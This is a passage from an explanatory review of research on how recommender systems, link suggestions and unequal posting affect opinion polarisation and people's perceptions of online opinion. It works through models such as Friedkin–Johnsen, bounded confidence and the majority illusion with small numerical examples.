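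Chueca Del Cerro (2024), in *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble*, switches like-minded networks and algorithmic filtering on and off to separate their effects. The model places 2,500 agents on a scale from "solely Spanish" to "solely Catalan", using data from a 2011 survey in one version, and exposes them to the media and to contacts online and offline. Networks of like-minded contacts produced more polarisation than random networks, and a filtering algorithm increased it further. The effect was smaller in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, whose users are rational Bayesians, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the laws of probability. Personalised recommendation still raised polarisation slightly but significantly, so the effect doesn't require biased reasoning.

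None of these filters has the aim a company would have. A model by Rossi and co-workers, summarised in Gezha and Kozitsin's *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026), comes closer. In it, a news aggregator picks stories to maximise the engagement of a single reader, who prefers stories that confirm her view and otherwise follows Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. The reader's opinion tends to become more extreme. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) studies a similar question for a whole network. It starts from Facebook's change to its news feed in January 2018 and compares four recommender designs, using models of behaviour, opinion and ties calibrated on Twitter data. It concludes that recommender systems make social networking sites more toxic. Its inputs are firmer than most, but calibrating users' behaviour doesn't by itself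 confirm the platform's simulated effects on them over the years.

### Suggesting new contacts

Platforms also recommend people, through features such as "People you may know". *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021) models a platform that suggests people who already share many contacts with the user. In the model, the resulting network is prone to polarisation and people end up in "inadvertent echo chambers", even if neither users nor the algorithm choose contacts by opinion.

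Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, treat this rule as one end of a range. Leaving out a small amount of noise, it is

chance of suggesting j to i is proportional to (number of shared contacts)^η

If one stranger shares four contacts with Ana and another shares two, the platform is twice as likely to suggest the first at η = 1 and four times as likely at η = 2. Ana accepts the suggestion and drops one of her existing contacts at random. The setting ρ ranges from suggestions based on shared contacts to suggestions based on how close people's opinions are to Ana's, and intermediate values mix the two.

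Opinions follow a step-by-step version of Baumann's rule. In each round a person keeps 99 per cent of her opinion and adds a push of at most 0.1 towards the side her contacts favour, which limits opinions to 10 in either direction. When suggestions are random, the whole population ends up on one side, close to that limit, so a population can come to agree on a radical view without ever splitting.

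Matching people by opinion and matching them by shared contacts both produced two camps once similarity mattered enough. Matching by opinion did so at an exponent of about 1 and gave balanced camps. Matching by shared contacts needed a higher exponent, and the population as a whole leaned to one side. Where opinion matching was strong, adding a little weight on shared contacts kept the network connected and favoured moderate opinions. Matching by shared contacts therefore divides people when it replaces random contact, but can hold them together when it is mixed into a filter based on opinion.

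Limiting new ties to contacts of contacts increased fragmentation in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026). The paper uses a version of the copy-or-rewire model with two opinions and 100 people, run 500 times at each setting. People who rewire always choose somebody who agrees with them. When they could choose anybody in the population, the network split into two large pieces, as in earlier work. When they could choose only a contact of a contact, it broke into many small echo chambers and isolated individuals. A plausible reason is that like-minded people who have lost their last mutual contact can no longer find each other. In clustered networks, the most common echo chamber size under this rule was about 8 per cent of the population. The two opinions also ended more evenly balanced, which means a higher variance.

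In Veider and colleagues' model, users already choose contacts by opinion, and the recommender only narrows that choice. This is why their conclusion about shared contacts can differ from that of Dantas Franco and colleagues. The two models differ less in how they treat friend suggestions than in what they assume people do without them.

Timing matters as well. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, 500 users see ten recommended posts alongside those of the accounts they follow, about fifteen each. They average what lies within their confidence threshold, and they sometimes swap an account they disagree with for the author of a recommended post they liked. If the platform recommends posts close to the user's opinion, the network segregates first and opinions separate afterwards. Individuals become isolated sooner, and the split arrives later but is more intense. If the platform recommends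 posts by people with similar contacts, opinions more typically separate first. An observer who measured only the spread of opinions halfway through would therefore rate the opinion-based platform as the healthier one, just before it split. (The measure of polarisation in this study is how closely the gaps between people's opinions match those of fully separated groups, not their variance.)

Starting conditions also matter a good deal. Gezha and Kozitsin describe a study by Cinus and co-workers in which suggested contacts increased echo chambers only if the network was already homophilic enough. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, tested well-known recommendation principles on real Twitter networks, assuming that users update their opinions by DeGroot's plain averaging. Some principles increased polarisation and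 others reduced it.

### When hiding opponents helps

In most of these models, a post from the other side either moves the reader closer to that side or has no effect, so hiding such posts can only remove a moderating influence. If readers instead move away from opinions far from their own, hiding those opinions removes a cause of division.

Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) found that the effect of personalisation depends largely on the model of influence. Keijzer and Mäs (2022) compare two kinds of model in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*. In what they call reinforcement models, which include argument exchange, biased assimilation and learning from approval, contact with like-minded people strengthens a person's opinion, so personalisation increases polarisation by supplying more of that contact. Mäs and Flache had already drawn this conclusion from their argument-exchange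 model. In rejection models, which rest on repulsive influence, personalisation prevents the encounters that push people apart. The most extreme users then meet only people slightly less extreme than themselves, who gradually draw them in until the population agrees.

A model with five people can reproduce the contradiction. Their opinions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and everybody hears everybody unless a filter is on. The filter hides from each person any opinion more than 0.5 away from their own. One run uses the repulsive rule described earlier, in which attraction turns into repulsion at a distance of 0.5, and each person adds up the shifts from everybody they hear. The other run uses Dandekar's biased assimilation with a bias of 1.

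| Influence rule | Final opinions without the filter | Final opinions with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsive influence | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 (variance 0.2) | All at about 0.5 (variance 0) |
| Biased assimilation | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 (variance 0.1) | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 (variance 0.2) |

The variance at the start is 0.125. Under repulsion, the person at 0.25 moves away from the one at 1 and reaches 0 within two rounds. The filter removes that push, and after five rounds all five people are within 0.02 of the centre. Under biased assimilation, the person at 0.25 hears slightly more support than opposition when nothing is hidden, and she moves towards the middle. The filter hides the strongest supporter she hears, the person at 1, so she now hears more opposition than support and moves to 0. The filter therefore gives the best outcome in the repulsion row and the worst in the biased assimilation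 row.

Even under repulsion, filtering closes a divide between two camps only if some people hold opinions in between. If camps at 0.2 and 0.8 with nobody between them met, they would drive each other to the ends of the scale. A filter that keeps them apart prevents this but leaves them permanently at 0.2 and 0.8. Liu and colleagues also found that a weaker push can leave a population more divided, which they think has implications for the design of personalised networks.

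Keijzer and Mäs criticise both sides of the public debate over personalisation. Those who blame it for polarisation assume reinforcement, usually without saying so. Those who don't blame it often argue that algorithms narrow people's exposure only a little, but Keijzer and Mäs reply that a small change can have a large effect near a tipping point. In Sîrbu's model, for example, at a threshold of 0.32, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 changes the outcome little, while raising it from 1 to 1.6 splits the population. Whether a real platform is near such a point is unknown, so the argument weakens confident claims that personalisation has little effect but doesn't show that it increases polarisation.

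Keijzer and Mäs judged the experimental evidence inconclusive on which rule people follow online. Support for reinforcement came mostly from face-to-face discussion, where people can exchange full arguments, while experiments on social networks gave conflicting results on rejection. They suspect that a mixture of the two is closest to the truth, but many mixtures are possible. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds the strongest evidence on what recommenders show people and weaker evidence at each step towards what people then believe. Whether filtering increases polarisation depends on this effect on beliefs. Chitra and Musco's administrator increases polarisation by hiding an opponent's post if the post would attract its average reader even slightly, but limits it if the post would repel her.

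## Could a platform redesign its recommendations to reduce polarisation?

If contact with opponents moderates people, a platform could add such contact instead of hiding it. Computer scientists have treated this as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the network that leaves people least divided once their opinions stop changing. Most of them use Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, under which people average their contacts' opinions with their own fixed innate opinion.

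### The least divided network

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, looked for the network that minimises polarisation plus disagreement, P + D, for a given total tie weight. They chose the sum because suggesting a tie that lowers one often raises the other. In their example, three people have innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and the platform can suggest a single tie.

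| Suggested tie | Final opinions | P | D | P + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two who agree | 0, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Between two who disagree | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

Connecting the two who agree causes no friction and changes nobody's mind. Connecting two who disagree causes some friction but halves the total. In any network, the total is

P + D = s̄ᵀ (L + I)⁻¹ s̄

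which is the earlier formula for polarisation with an exponent of −1 in place of −2. Musco and colleagues proved that this sum is convex in the tie weights. Roughly, it forms a single bowl, so a computer that keeps moving downhill will reach the best network. Disagreement alone has no such guarantee.

They ran the search on the Twitter and Reddit networks that Chitra and Musco later used. The best networks looked closer to random than to the two clusters they had expected, one on each side of the average opinion. On Twitter, the best network connected about 120,000 of the roughly 150,000 possible pairs of users, so most users were weakly tied to most others. A platform would not need that many ties, because a thinned-out version with 3,455, fewer than the real network had, did almost exactly as well. In tests with artificial opinions, random networks also came close to the best possible score,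 while networks dominated by a few hubs did worse.

The reported size of the improvement is much less reliable. P + D fell from 199.8 to 30.1 on Twitter and from 138 to 0.0022 on Reddit, the latter a reduction of about 60,000-fold. The Reddit result is impossible under the formula, because ties with a total weight of m can shrink P + D by a factor of at most 1 + 2m, or about 18,000 for Reddit's 8,969 ties. The Twitter starting value is also too high, since 548 people with innate opinions between 0 and 1 could produce at most 137. The Reddit starting value may have been calculated without subtracting the average opinion, in which case 556 people who all agreed on 0.5 would score 139, close to the reported 138.

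### Penalising concentrated changes

In Chitra and Musco's model, a network administrator reweights ties to minimise disagreement alone, which increases polarisation. Their remedy is to have the administrator minimise disagreement plus a penalty equal to 0.2 times the sum of the squared tie weights. With the penalty, polarisation on the Twitter and Reddit networks rose by at most 4 per cent, however much the administrator could change the weights, compared with more than 4,000 per cent without it. Disagreement rose by at most 5 per cent with the penalty.

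The penalty works because each user's total tie weight is fixed, and a fixed total has the smallest sum of squares when it is spread evenly. Ten units of weight spread evenly over five contacts give a sum of squares of 20, while the same weight spread over a hundred contacts gives 1. Chitra and Musco explain that the administrator therefore makes small changes to many ties instead of large changes to a few. This protects the few ties between communities that a fragile consensus depends on.

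The two-community example from the last section shows how strong the effect is. Each side has 100 people, and each person has five ties across the divide and, say, 20 within her own side. Opinions settle at ±0.09, so a pair on opposite sides has a squared difference of only 0.033. An administrator with no penalty and no limit on changes would still cut every cross-tie to remove that small disagreement. With the penalty, adding weight to a pair raises the total the administrator is minimising by the squared difference plus 0.8 times the pair's existing weight, per unit added. This increase is equal for all pairs when each same-side pair has just 0.04 more weight than each opposite-side pair. If the limit on changes allows it, the administrator then gives each person about 10.5 units of contact across the divide, up from five. The penalty pushes the network towards the nearly random one that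 Musco and colleagues found.

The 5 per cent is small only by one measure. An administrator who set out to reduce disagreement fails to do so, and a company would want to know how much engagement it loses compared with a fully personalised feed. The model's only measure of engagement is disagreement.

### Do relevant suggestions have to raise conflict?

Platforms suggest new contacts whom users are likely to accept, and these are often people like themselves. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, asked whether such suggestions must raise conflict, by which they mean P + D. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, a new tie of weight 1 between i and j changes it by

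−(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + r)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two people's opinions before the tie and r measures how far apart they are in the network. It is 2 for two people with no ties at all and approaches 0 for two people whom many paths connect. The change is never positive, so adding a tie cannot increase conflict. For two isolated people at +1 and −1, it is −4/3, and P + D falls from 2 to 2/3.

The most useful tie for reducing conflict joins two people who disagree strongly but are already close in the network. Friend suggestions also favour people who are close in the network, so a relevant suggestion can reduce conflict.

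Wang and Kleinberg tested how often predicting ties accurately also reduces conflict. They removed 100 real ties from each of the Reddit and Twitter networks and mixed them with pairs who had no tie. They then used thirteen methods to distribute weight among the candidates, and only the real ties took effect. They scored each method by its reduction in conflict as a share of the best possible reduction. On Reddit, one neural network trained to predict ties scored as high as 0.95, while a simple comparison of two people's contact lists mostly scored below 0.2. A method designed only to reduce conflict was the worst at finding real ties but usually scored highest, because the few it found reduced conflict so effectively. More accurate prediction sometimes reduced conflict more, but not always.

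One limit of these results is that the guarantee covers only the sum of polarisation and disagreement, so polarisation alone can rise. Suppose Ben (innate opinion 0.6) and Cleo (−0.9) are connected and Ana (0) has no ties. Ben settles at 0.1, Cleo at −0.4 and Ana at 0. If the platform connects Ana to Ben, his opinion moves towards hers, so he pulls Cleo less and Cleo settles at −0.41. Disagreement falls from 0.25 to 0.24, but polarisation rises from 0.140 to 0.147.

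By the conservation law from the last section, any change to the network that lowers conflict (P + D) raises disagreement plus internal conflict (D + I) by the same amount. Wang and Kleinberg treat D + I as a measure of unhappiness, so by their measure reducing conflict makes people less happy, a paradox they leave unresolved. The law also means that Musco and colleagues' best network is the one in which people are under the most social pressure.

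The guarantee also assumes that nobody drops a tie. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) keeps the same influence rule but has users drop a tenth of their ties in each round, mostly with people they disagree with, and the platform replaces these with ties to friends of friends. Polarisation rose steeply, but it stayed low if either the dropped ties or the new ones were chosen at random. Without permanent ties, the network broke apart and polarisation came close to its maximum. Making even a small percentage of ties permanent, such as those with family or colleagues, limited polarisation significantly. A platform might imitate this by continuing to show posts from a few contacts however the user reacts to them.

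Another option is to base recommendations on a mixture of opinion similarity and shared contacts, which Dantas Franco and colleagues tested. Where matching by opinion was strong, opinions were least extreme when opinion similarity had between half and three quarters of the weight and the preference for shared contacts was weak. Everybody moved to one side when opinion had less weight, while the two camps separated and grew more extreme when it had more. Polarisation was lowest when the whole population agreed on a radical view, so the mixture that best reduced extremity was not the one that best reduced polarisation. Purely random suggestions would also have avoided a split, but Dantas Franco and colleagues note that hardly any platform would adopt them.

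### If contact repels

Each of these designs relies on contact pulling people together. Robert Axelrod, whose model of culture appeared earlier, later studied what happens when it can also push them apart. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, placed 100 people on a scale from 0 to 1, most of them near the middle. When two people meet, one moves a quarter of the distance towards the other if they are within a set tolerance, and the same fraction away if they are not. Two people a distance d apart interact with probability

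(1/2)^(d/E)

where E is exposure. At E = 0.1, people half the scale apart interact 3 per cent of the time, and at E = 0.5 they do so 50 per cent of the time.

Tolerance mattered most. At 0.25 or below, people ended up at the two extremes unless exposure was very low, and at 0.55 or above they converged. Between those values, exposure, which a platform can control, also mattered. With a tolerance of 0.3, a moderate majority lasted at an exposure of 0.1 or less, but the population quickly polarised at 0.15 or more. Musco and colleagues' nearly random network, in which people hear from everybody, would amount to very high exposure.

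The other measures varied widely in their effect:

- Making people respond less to each encounter slowed the process but rarely changed the outcome.
- A shock that moved everybody in the same direction produced consensus only if it covered at least three quarters of the scale, which puts the whole population near one end.
- A slight pull back to one's own starting position worked very well. If people felt it instead of meeting somebody on 1 per cent of their turns, polarisation was roughly halved, and at 4 per cent or more it stayed close to its low starting level.

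Axelrod and colleagues attribute this pull to economic self-interest and consider it their most promising result for policy. The pull resembles the innate opinions in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, though it is not obvious how a platform could strengthen it. A few extremists could also help to keep moderates together by repelling those who strayed towards them.

Avoiding conflict does not reliably prevent polarisation among people who repel each other, either. Coscia and Rossi (2022), in *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, simulated 942 users and 800 news sources with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Users share posts close to their own opinion, flag posts outside their tolerance, and drop friends and sources outside it. Sources move to their audience's average opinion if that would bring them fewer flags. Although users and sources all try to reduce conflict,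 with a tolerance of 0.1 they formed a moderate cluster and one at each extreme. When users were also very easily swayed, the moderate cluster disappeared.

In Coscia and Rossi's model, dropping ties did not protect users, because friends still shared posts far from their own views, which pushed them further towards the extremes. More sharing enlarged the extreme clusters when tolerance was low but drew people closer to neutral when it was high. How firmly sources resisted flags made almost no difference to polarisation. Coscia and Rossi conclude that platforms are right to limit the circulation of polarising posts.

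Coscia and Rossi's title attributes polarisation to conflict avoidance, but their model can't separate its effect from that of repulsion. A single tolerance setting determines when users flag a post, when they drop a friend and when they move away from an opinion, so lowering it increases both avoidance and repulsion. The comparison with real data is also weak. Coscia and Rossi compared 256 combinations of settings with Twitter users' leanings in the abortion debate, and the correlations ranged from −0.49 to 0.72. The best fits had low tolerance and users who were easily swayed, but that may only show which settings produce a similar distribution.

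### What the platform would need to know

A platform that adopted any of these remedies would be relying on one assumed rule of influence. As the last section showed, contact that draws two camps together under averaging can drive them apart under repulsion. Chitra and Musco suggest testing their administrator under bounded confidence, but did not do so. Mixing might have no effect under that rule, because distant camps would ignore each other. Dantas Franco and colleagues also leave bounded confidence to later work, along with people who react against their contacts.

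Much of the later research has improved the calculation but kept the same rule for how users' opinions change. For example, the method in Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues' *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (2025) can adjust 3 million tie weights at once, but it still assumes that opinions follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The same tools can be used for other purposes. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) adds ties to correct how opinions appear to users, and *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) adds them to move the median opinion, which a platform could do to tilt a debate.

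Most designs also assume that the platform knows users' opinions. In practice it sees their clicks, and privacy settings may hide some of the ties between them. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender for these conditions. It uses clicks to estimate users' opinions and the effect of its own recommendations, then balances getting more clicks against keeping opinions close to neutral. In simulations it greatly reduced extremity while keeping engagement high, although the simulated users again followed a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule.

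Getting users to accept recommendations is a harder problem, because the ties that reduce conflict most join people who disagree. Musco and colleagues let the platform set every tie weight, and Dantas Franco and colleagues assume users accept every suggestion. Wang and Kleinberg are more careful, since only ties that really existed could take effect in their test, but people had already chosen to form those ties.

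Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, account for user satisfaction in the design of their recommender. It chooses posts based on the user's wider network, and the people who write the posts adapt to their audiences. Including more distant contacts reduces the number of opinion clusters, but it also gives users posts further from their own views, and their satisfaction falls.

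## Why can a network look more divided than it is?

Like the recommenders in the last section, users have to estimate what other users think, but they see only the posts that reach them. The perception gap is the difference between the actual distribution of opinions in a network and the distribution a member perceives.

Suppose eight people hold a neutral opinion of 0 and two extremists hold +1 and −1. Each neutral person has ties to both extremists and to nobody else. The variance of opinion in the whole population is 0.2, but the variance of the opinions each neutral person hears is 1, the highest possible. A neutral person could easily conclude that she is the only moderate left, although 80 per cent of the population is neutral.

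### Well-connected minorities

In this network, the extremists have eight contacts each and everybody else has two. The average is 3.2, so eight people in ten have fewer contacts than their contacts do. Sociologists call this the friendship paradox, and it occurs wherever some people have more contacts than others. Well-connected people appear in many circles, so others see their opinions disproportionately often.

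Now let both hubs hold view A and the other eight people hold view B. All eight see only A among their contacts, although A has 20 per cent support. If instead two of the eight hold A and everyone else holds B, A's support and the ties are unchanged, but each hub sees A in a quarter of its contacts and nobody else sees it. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named the first case the majority illusion in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*. Their example has 14 people, three of whom have some trait. With one placement of the three, all the others see the trait in at least half of their contacts, and with another placement nobody does.

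Two formulas show what the illusion depends on. The chance that a random tie leads to somebody with the trait is

share of people with the trait × (their average number of contacts / everybody's average number of contacts)

For the hubs who hold A, this is 0.2 × 8/3.2 = 0.5. That is already far above 20 per cent, but the eight see A in all of their contacts, because the hubs' ties run only to people with few ties. Lerman and her co-authors therefore use a separate chance, q, that any one contact of a person with k contacts has the trait. If the contacts are independent of one another, the chance that she sees the trait in most of them is

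Σ (k choose n) qⁿ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, summed over every n greater than k/2

where "k choose n" is the number of ways to pick n contacts out of k. With three contacts, the chance is 10 per cent if q is 0.2 and 65 per cent if q is 0.6. With 25 contacts it is below one in a thousand if q is 0.2 and about 85 per cent if q is 0.6. Having many contacts therefore protects people from bad luck, but not from a network that systematically shows them the wrong people.

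Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people with a few large hubs and gave a trait to 5 per cent of members. In the network with the largest hubs, between 60 and 80 per cent of members could see the trait in most of their contacts. The effect was much weaker in networks where people had similar numbers of contacts. In a real network of 1,490 political blogs, up to 60 or 70 per cent of blogs could see the trait in most of their contacts when 20 per cent had it. Digg, a news-sharing site, and a network of physicists who had written papers together were less susceptible to the effect, because their well-connected members tend to link to each other.

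These figures show only what is possible, because the researchers moved the trait around the network until it was concentrated among well-connected members instead of using the blogs' actual opinions. A well-known small example has the same limit. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) places a trait on eight of the 34 members of a karate club and finds that 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends.

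Later work has examined which networks allow the illusion. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) shows that in some networks opinions can be placed so that every member is misled, while in others no placement misleads most members. In simulations, the most susceptible networks were those whose hubs connect to people with few ties. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) finds that the illusion disappears as a purely random network grows. In a more realistic model with hubs and local clusters, most members of a very large network are almost certain to be misled under some settings.

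### Like-minded contacts

Homophily distorts perception even when everyone has the same number of contacts. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) defines a person's perception bias as the minority's share of her contacts divided by its share of the population. A bias of 1 means her perception is accurate. If the minority is a third of the population but only a sixth of her contacts, her bias is 0.5, and she thinks the minority is half its real size.

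For whole groups, they count ties. Let M_aa be the number of ties inside the minority, M_bb the number inside the majority and M_ab the number between the two. Then

minority's bias = (1/f) × 2M_aa / (2M_aa + M_ab)

majority's bias = (1/f) × M_ab / (2M_bb + M_ab)

Ties inside a group count twice because they appear in two members' contact lists. For 20 minority members and 80 majority members with ten contacts each, the formulas give:

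| Share of minority members' contacts within the minority | Size of the minority as its own members see it | Size of the minority as the majority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% (random mixing) | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the third row, both groups believe they are the majority. Psychologists call overestimating how common one's own view is "false consensus". In the first row, where people mix mainly with the other group, each group underestimates its own size, which is "false uniqueness". The smaller the minority, the larger its possible error, since its bias can reach 1/f.

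Homophily therefore doesn't always make a population look more divided. If the two groups hold opinions of +1 and −1, the true variance is 0.64. In the third row, majority members see a variance of 0.36 among their contacts and minority members see 0.96, so the network looks fairly united to the majority and almost evenly split to the minority.

To test this, researchers surveyed 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea. Participants said whether they had certain attributes, such as smoking or giving to charity, and estimated how common each one was among the adults they met face to face at least twice a year and in the whole country. National surveys supplied the true figures. Where people's contacts were mostly like them, members of a minority overestimated its size and members of the majority underestimated it. Where contacts were mixed, these errors were much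 smaller or reversed. Errors also grew as the minority got smaller.

The main weakness of the survey is that each participant estimated the make-up of both her contacts and her country. Someone who assumes that everyone resembles her would get both wrong in the same direction, which would look like an effect of her network. Participants also overestimated very small minorities, even when the model predicted the opposite. Lee and Karimi's team suggest that random mistakes cause this, because an estimate for a group of 3 per cent can be far too high but only slightly too low.

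The biases calculated in six real networks also followed the model, provided that the two groups could differ in their homophily. Without that allowance, the model failed for women on the programming site GitHub, who made up 6 per cent of the site's members. Five of the networks concerned gender and one concerned topics in physics, so they are not evidence that people misjudge political opinion. The calculation also assumes that people know only what their contacts tell them, but people also read polls and watch the news.

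When simulated people averaged their own estimates with those of their contacts, their accuracy improved in networks where the groups mixed. It barely changed in homophilous networks, because their contacts' perceptions were much like their own.

### A few people write most of the posts

People online see each other's opinions through posts, and some people post far more than others. Suppose 10 people with extreme opinions post 20 times each and 90 moderates post once each. The extremists write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69 per cent. If half of the extremists are at +1, half are at −1 and the moderates are at 0, the variance of opinion is 0.1 among people and 0.69 among posts. Researchers who want to measure polarisation among users can overstate it for the same reason if they count tweets instead.

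Online posting is unequal. In *Census of Twitter users*, which covers South Korea, 10 per cent of users wrote about 80 per cent of tweets, and more than half wrote almost none. Political posting seems even more concentrated. TechSpot reports psychologist Jay Van Bavel's estimate that 10 per cent of users produce about 97 per cent of political tweets. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), Van Bavel, Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario compare social media to a funhouse mirror because the norms people see there tend to be more extreme than those offline.

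Unequal posting produces this distortion only if heavy posters hold different opinions from everyone else. If the busiest 10 per cent held the same mixture of opinions as other users, their posts would give a fair picture on average. On political topics, heavy posters seem to differ. In Baumann's Twitter data, described earlier, more active users held more extreme positions on abortion, Obamacare and gun control.

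People do not seem to correct for how much a small share of accounts posts. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared public beliefs with data on all active Reddit accounts over 18 months. About 3 per cent of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, and those accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, about 16 times as much per account as the rest. Part of this association arises because heavy posters have more chances to write a toxic comment. In the first of three studies, participants guessed that 38 per cent of accounts had posted something severely toxic and that these accounts wrote 38 per cent of the content. Their estimate of the content was close, but they overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of about 13.

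Participants made this mistake even though they understood the word "toxic". In the second study, they were good at telling which comments a classifier had labelled severely toxic, yet 177 of the 185 overestimated how many accounts wrote such comments. The size of the error depends on the definition, however. The 3 per cent figure covers accounts that wrote comments the classifier predicts nine in ten readers would find severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, the true figure is 33 per cent, which is fairly close to the average guess of about 41 per cent across the three studies.

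### Misjudging anger and opponents

Readers can also misjudge individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a contentious political topic and asked how outraged they had felt. Other Americans read the tweets and rated the writers' outrage. In three studies, readers' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than writers' on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness. The more time people spent on social media to learn about politics, the more they overestimated outrage, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

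The researchers then built two news feeds from these tweets. Authors reported the same level of outrage in both, but readers had greatly overestimated the outrage of the tweets in one feed. People who saw that feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.8 out of 7, against 3.5 for the other feed. The same tweets averaged 5.3 when rated one at a time, so people seem to give more weight to the angriest posts when they judge a whole network.

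In a final experiment, 1,200 participants guessed how warmly members of the network felt towards each political side, on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100.

| Feed | Own side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets whose outrage readers greatly overestimate | 75 | 16 | 59 |
| Tweets whose outrage readers judge more accurately | 56 | 48 | 8 |

The choice of tweets thus determined whether the network seemed almost neutral or bitterly hostile. Participants who saw the first feed also thought that the network was more extreme and that it was more accepting of outrage. These are beliefs about affective polarisation, and the experiment did not measure whether participants' own feelings changed.

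Brady and colleagues could not fully determine whether readers misread the tweets or authors wrote more angrily than they felt. They lean towards misreading, because reading habits predicted the mismatch and authors' histories of likes and shares did not. Either way, unequal posting cannot explain the mismatch, because readers rated individual tweets. A feed that sampled everyone equally could still look angrier than the people posting in it were.

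Surveys find similar errors about political parties. In 2019 the organisation More in Common reported that Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as actually did. Joseph Mernyk and co-workers found in 2022 that Americans estimated the other party's support for political violence at more than three times its real level. Telling people the true figure reduced their own support for violence by about a third, and some effect remained a month later. Such errors aren't unique to social media, because people also learn about their opponents from television, politicians and friends.

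Correcting a belief about social media users has narrower effects. In their third study, Lee, Neumann and colleagues told some of 611 participants how few accounts post toxic comments or false news, while the rest read about the history of Reddit. The corrected group felt better, saw less moral decline in the country and were more likely to realise that other Americans also disliked harmful content. Their general cynicism and trust in human nature did not change, though the researchers had expected them to. The study covered beliefs about toxic users, not parties, so it doesn't show that such a correction would reduce partisan hostility. Brady's team also doubts that a correction would last if people return every day to the feed that misled them.

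### Acting on a false picture

A mistaken impression of what most people think can become true when people act on it. In the ten-person network whose hubs hold A, suppose that holders of B switch to A once more than half of their contacts hold A, and that nobody switches back. All eight holders of B then switch at once, raising A's share from 20 to 100 per cent. If two poorly connected people hold A instead of the hubs, nobody switches. Plain averaging also brings everybody to the hubs' opinion if the hubs listen to no one, as with accounts that have many followers and follow nobody.

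People can also act on a false impression of what others think without changing their own minds. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called one such process the spiral of silence. People who think their view is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it appear even less popular, so more of its supporters keep quiet.

A simple model needs only a threshold for each person, which is the share of posts that must support her view before she will post. Suppose 45 people hold A, 55 hold B and everybody sees every post. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then when 30 per cent of posts support A, 30 per cent of its supporters are willing to post. Everybody posts in the first round. If s is A's share of posts, its share in the next round is

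new s = 45s / (45s + 55(1 − s))

A's share falls from 45 per cent to 40, 35 and 31, and eventually to nothing. The variance of people's opinions has not changed at all, but the discussion looks unanimous. (The spiral has therefore made this population look less divided than it is.)

Bots, or automated accounts, can reverse the outcome because they never fall silent. With b bots that always post for A,

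new s = (45s + b) / (45s + b + 55(1 − s))

A's share of posts settles at s = b/10, where b is the number of bots and 10 is the difference in size between the two camps. Six bots, fewer than 6 per cent of all accounts, give A most of the posts by the third round and 60 per cent in the long run. The number of bots required depends on how close the camps are in size, not on how many people take part. Björn Ross and co-workers ran a fuller model on networks in 2019. They found that in a highly polarised population, bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of members could be enough to tip the apparent majority in two cases out of three, depending on the network's density and the bots' positions in it.

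Homophily narrows people's view of the network, but it also offers some protection against a spiral of silence. In the earlier table, members of a 20 per cent minority who have 60 per cent of their contacts inside the group see themselves as the majority, so they have no reason to go quiet. A spiral in which everybody sees every post describes a public comment section better than it describes a group of friends.

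Empirical evidence supports only part of the spiral of silence theory. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 commented. People who saw the discussions as toxic and the group as polarised were more likely to stay silent, as the theory would suggest. But among those who commented, people with these perceptions tended to comment more. So did people who perceived a larger gap between their own views and the group's, which is the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

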